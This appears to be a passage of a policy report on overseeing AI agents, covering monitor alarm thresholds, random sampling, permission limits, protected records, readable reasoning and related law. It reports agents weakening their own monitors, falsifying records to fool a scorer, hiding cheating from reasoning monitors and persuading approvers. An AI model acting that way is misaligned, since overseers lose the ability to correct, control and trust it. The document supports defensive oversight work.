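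| Setting | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Alarms per day | Harmful actions the reviewers find per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 1% | 10,010 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 1,009 | 9 |
| Lenient | 70% | 0.01% | 107 | 7 |

The sensitive setting flags the largest number of harmful actions, but reviewers find the fewest under it because they get through only 12% of the alarms. This assumes they pick alarms at random and recognise every harmful action they see. They could read the most suspicious alarms first, but that amounts to using a less sensitive setting.

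With enough reviewers, the choice of setting depends on how much damage a missed action would do. If reviewers earn £40 an hour, each check costs £2. Moving from the middle setting to the sensitive one adds about 9,000 alarms and catches 0.9 more harmful actions a day, so each extra catch costs about £20,000. Under the expected-loss rule, this is worth paying if the average missed action would do more than £20,000 of damage. It would be worth it for agents that run a power station, but not for agents that tidy up test files.

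A company can use different settings for different actions. If only 10,000 of the million actions could do lasting damage, the sensitive setting would raise about 100 false alarms a day on those, which ten reviewers could comfortably check. For low-stakes actions, Korbak and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the developer can easily have the model generate a different action. This spares the reviewers but gives a misbehaving agent another chance to produce something the monitor misses.

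None of these settings helps much against adaptive failure. If an agent's harmful actions look just like its ordinary work, the sensitive monitor will flag them at the same 1% rate as everything else and catch one every ten days.

### Reading a random sample

People can look for such actions by reading a random sample, since an action doesn't have to look suspicious to be in it. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the million actions each day, which takes about eight people. The chance that the sample includes at least one of that day's ten harmful actions is

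1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

Over a year there are 3,650 harmful actions, and the chance that reviewers read at least one rises to about 97%. If they recognise only half of the harmful actions they read, the chance that they recognise at least one is about 84%.

Sampling is good at revealing a recurring problem that the monitor misses, and it gives the company an independent estimate of the monitor's miss rate. It offers little protection against a single catastrophic action, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample.

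### Limits on what an agent can reach

Limits on permissions, like several of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, don't depend on anyone recognising a harmful action. Software outside the model should enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats such enforcement as one of the main challenges for companies whose agents must comply with European law.

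Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April, before it knew about its models' break-ins. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customer data. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

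Limiting agents' access is expensive, but much of the benefit comes from guarding against threats other than misaligned AI. The same limits hinder criminals, foreign spies and dishonest employees, and they contain the damage from honest mistakes. The lasting drawback is that agents become less useful because they have to stop and ask for access. People who handle these requests all day may start approving them without checking, and an agent could influence them by giving a plausible reason.

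### Keeping the builders, the monitors and the records apart

An agent that writes code for its own monitor can weaken it, as OpenAI's coding agents did during routine work. The simplest remedy is to prevent agents from changing their own monitoring without approval from someone who doesn't depend on their output. Separating the monitoring team from the product team also helps, because engineers under pressure to finish a product have a reason to see the monitor's alarms as a nuisance.

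Outsiders can provide more separation. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors, including that they cover every internal use of agents, would detect a rogue deployment, and are trustworthy. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. But outsiders need access to valuable secrets and time to learn how a company works. Replacing a monitor with another company's model is easier, but it adds less protection than one might expect because different models make many of the same mistakes.

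Evaluators and monitors depend on records of what the agents did. If an agent can edit its own record, even a careful reviewer may reach the wrong conclusion. Protected records, which the agent can't change or delete, don't prevent harm, but they let people discover it later and find out how it happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) could cover even the January break-in because the company had kept its transcripts.

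Anthropic now plans to go further. According to thezvi, its goal is an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical AI development activities and AI systems that search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by staff. Employees would lose some privacy, and such extensive central logs would be an attractive target for hackers, which are both bigger drawbacks than the cost of storage.

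### Slowing down where harm is permanent

Slower deployment delays a system's benefits as well as its dangers, so its value depends largely on what people do with the time.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the reinforcement learning environments it uses to train its models for about a month. Engineers were creating environments faster than the company could check them. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and put those back only after fixing them. The pause was productive because staff knew what problems to look for and how to find them.

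Slower deployment still makes most sense for uses such as running a power grid, where one failure could be permanent.

| Design choice | Random failure | Adaptive failure | Influence | Main cost | Worth having if evasion is very unlikely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Strong | Weak if the agent can keep trying | Weak if the agent can persuade the approver | Delay | Yes, for actions nobody can undo |
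| Review afterwards | Good if the harm is repairable | Moderate, since the whole session is visible | Weak if reviewers rely on the agent's own account | Harm comes first | Yes |
| Limits on permissions | Strong | Strong, unless the limits have a flaw | Strong, apart from exceptions people grant | Less useful agents | Yes |
| Separate builders and monitors | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Staff, and sharing secrets | Some, since it also catches a developer's own errors |
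| Human review by sampling | Good for measuring misses | Good for repeated harm, poor for a single act | Good if people read original records | Reviewers' time | Yes, with a small sample |
| Protected records | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards | Strong against false evidence | Privacy and security | Yes |
| Slower deployment | Limits the damage | Helps if the time brings better tests | Helps if the time brings better tests | Lost benefits | Only where harm is permanent |

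### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

The hardest choice is whether developers should grade the reasoning a model writes while it works. Grading it during training may teach the model to reason better or more safely, but it may also teach the model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader.

Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks out of 1,000 and states its plan to cheat in its reasoning on 90 of them. A monitor that reads the reasoning misses the other ten. The developer then trains the model with a penalty for writing about cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by writing about it less. It does some of each, and now cheats on 40 tasks but mentions it in only four. Cheating has fallen by more than half, but the number of cases the monitor misses has risen from ten to 36.

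If the training had instead reduced cheating to five tasks, the developer would be better off even if the monitor missed all five. But the developer needs a way to tell which happened. Because the reasoning is no longer reliable, a model that cheats on 40 tasks and mentions four may look better than one that cheats on five and admits to all five.

Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, recommended that developers measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might return to an earlier version. They did not ask for a ban on training that grades a model's reasoning. If it dramatically improved alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly, they thought the loss might be justified.

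They also warned about less direct pressures. Grading only a model's final answers can affect its reasoning, because the same parts of the model produce both. Using a monitor to find and repair faulty training exercises may have a similar effect over several training runs, because the remaining cheating is the kind the monitor missed. Even showing users the reasoning could add pressure, because companies would then want it to look respectable.

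### What developers have done since

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) took much the same position in January. The Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies, recommended more research and common standards. It described readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity that technical and commercial pressures could end, but said that grading the reasoning might still prove to be the right choice. The brief is more a statement of concern than a commitment, since a company could follow it and still train on its models' reasoning.

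Anthropic says it works hard to avoid training against its models' reasoning, but it has repeatedly done so by accident. In the spring, it disclosed that about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning had been visible to the system that assigned rewards, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier error had also exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

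In August, Anthropic published estimates for more models. These give the share of training episodes in which the reasoning was exposed to grading, as thezvi quotes them:

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The new figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% from the spring, but the two may not measure exactly the same thing. According to thezvi, Anthropic believes the exposure made that model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor. Nobody has shown how much exposure is harmful, so it is hard to say whether 0.2% is harmless.

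Anthropic also admitted that it found more sources of exposure after thinking it had removed almost all of them. thezvi concludes that the true figures may be higher and that people should also trust the reasoning of Anthropic's future models less. That seems fair until outsiders can check the fixes. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing numbers that make it look careless, and it has since added technical barriers against accidental exposure.

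Changes in how models work could matter more than accidents in training. In September, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". This technique lets a model run calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more reasoning before it writes anything. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would miss those unwritten steps, however carefully the model was trained.

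Redwood Research proposes that outside evaluators verify roughly how much hidden step-by-step reasoning each company's most capable models, including internal prototypes, can do. The evaluators could interview employees instead of inspecting the designs, and employees would have a way to report false claims. The public would learn whether the industry was moving away from readable reasoning, but not how any particular model works.

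Keeping reasoning readable also takes more computing. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a developer could often replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model was equally capable and easier to monitor, but cost more to run. This trade is fairly attractive because the developer can reverse it at any time. Readable reasoning also helps people find mistakes and badly designed tests, so it is useful even if no model ever tries to evade a monitor. It is harder to say whether readable reasoning is worth giving up a much more capable design.

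### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in dealing directly with AI systems that deceive their monitors. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Deception by a model counts as such an incident if it meets all of these conditions:

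- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- It happens in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law defines catastrophic risk partly by size, as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

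The definition's conditions leave room for argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation, but it was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. Some of them made false entries in their records to fool an imagined scorer. Lawyers could dispute whether that subverts the developer's monitoring and whether such clumsy attempts demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that escapes notice without deceiving anyone would not meet the definition.

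The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitors will have less to report. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to explain how they manage the risk that models used internally will circumvent oversight.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

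Even then, Article 14 won't cover many of the agents that matter most here. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but ordinarily not one that writes and tests code. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. That gives companies a legal reason to keep good records.

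The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses the problem more directly. It is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they meet binding duties under the Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Signatories that develop the most capable models must assess the risk of loss of control. The Code lists deception as a possible source of this risk and transparency into a model's reasoning as an emerging safeguard. If a model copies its own weights out of the company, the developer must report it within five days.

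None of these rules sets a maximum miss rate for monitors or forbids training on a model's reasoning.

In the United States, companies have made further promises that are not legally binding. Six of them signed a White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord calls for independent audits and strong internal controls, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with board reviews and standards for their controls to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). OpenAI has also published six reports on its models' behaviour and a voluntary system for disclosing misalignment (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*).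 The system can cover cases that do not meet SB 53's conditions, but a company can drop a voluntary system when it has bad news to disclose.

### What all three positions can accept

People who disagree about how dangerous AI systems will become can still agree on many of these design choices. Tight permissions, protected records, small random samples, automatically requiring approval for irreversible actions, and letting outsiders test the monitors all help against ordinary mistakes and outside attackers. Avoiding accidental training on a model's reasoning takes some engineering time and preserves evidence that everyone wants. Someone persuaded by MIRI would add that none of these measures will hold against a superintelligence, but they are still worth using today.

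People will disagree about what a good record should allow an AI agent to do. Suppose an agent has worked for a year without a serious incident and its developer wants to give it control of more systems. On the engineering view, any organisation comes to trust a new employee in the same way, and the developer should go ahead if people can repair the likely damage. Those who want published safety arguments would first ask for evidence that the monitors would have caught serious misbehaviour, and would let the permission expire when a new model arrived. On MIRI's view, a year of good behaviour with little power is very weak evidence of what the agent would do with more.

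The same disagreement affects how much to spend on safeguards that mainly protect against evasion by capable systems, such as an expensive outside monitor for every high-impact action. It also determines whether slowing down should mean delaying one risky use by a month or halting work on more capable systems entirely.

This disagreement will probably first matter when companies decide whether to keep models' reasoning readable. If a design with hidden reasoning is much more capable, people who take the engineering view could favour adopting it with tighter permissions, whereas those who expect models to become good at hiding would give up a lot of capability to avoid it. Companies would do well to debate this before they adopt such a design, because going back will be expensive once their products depend on it.
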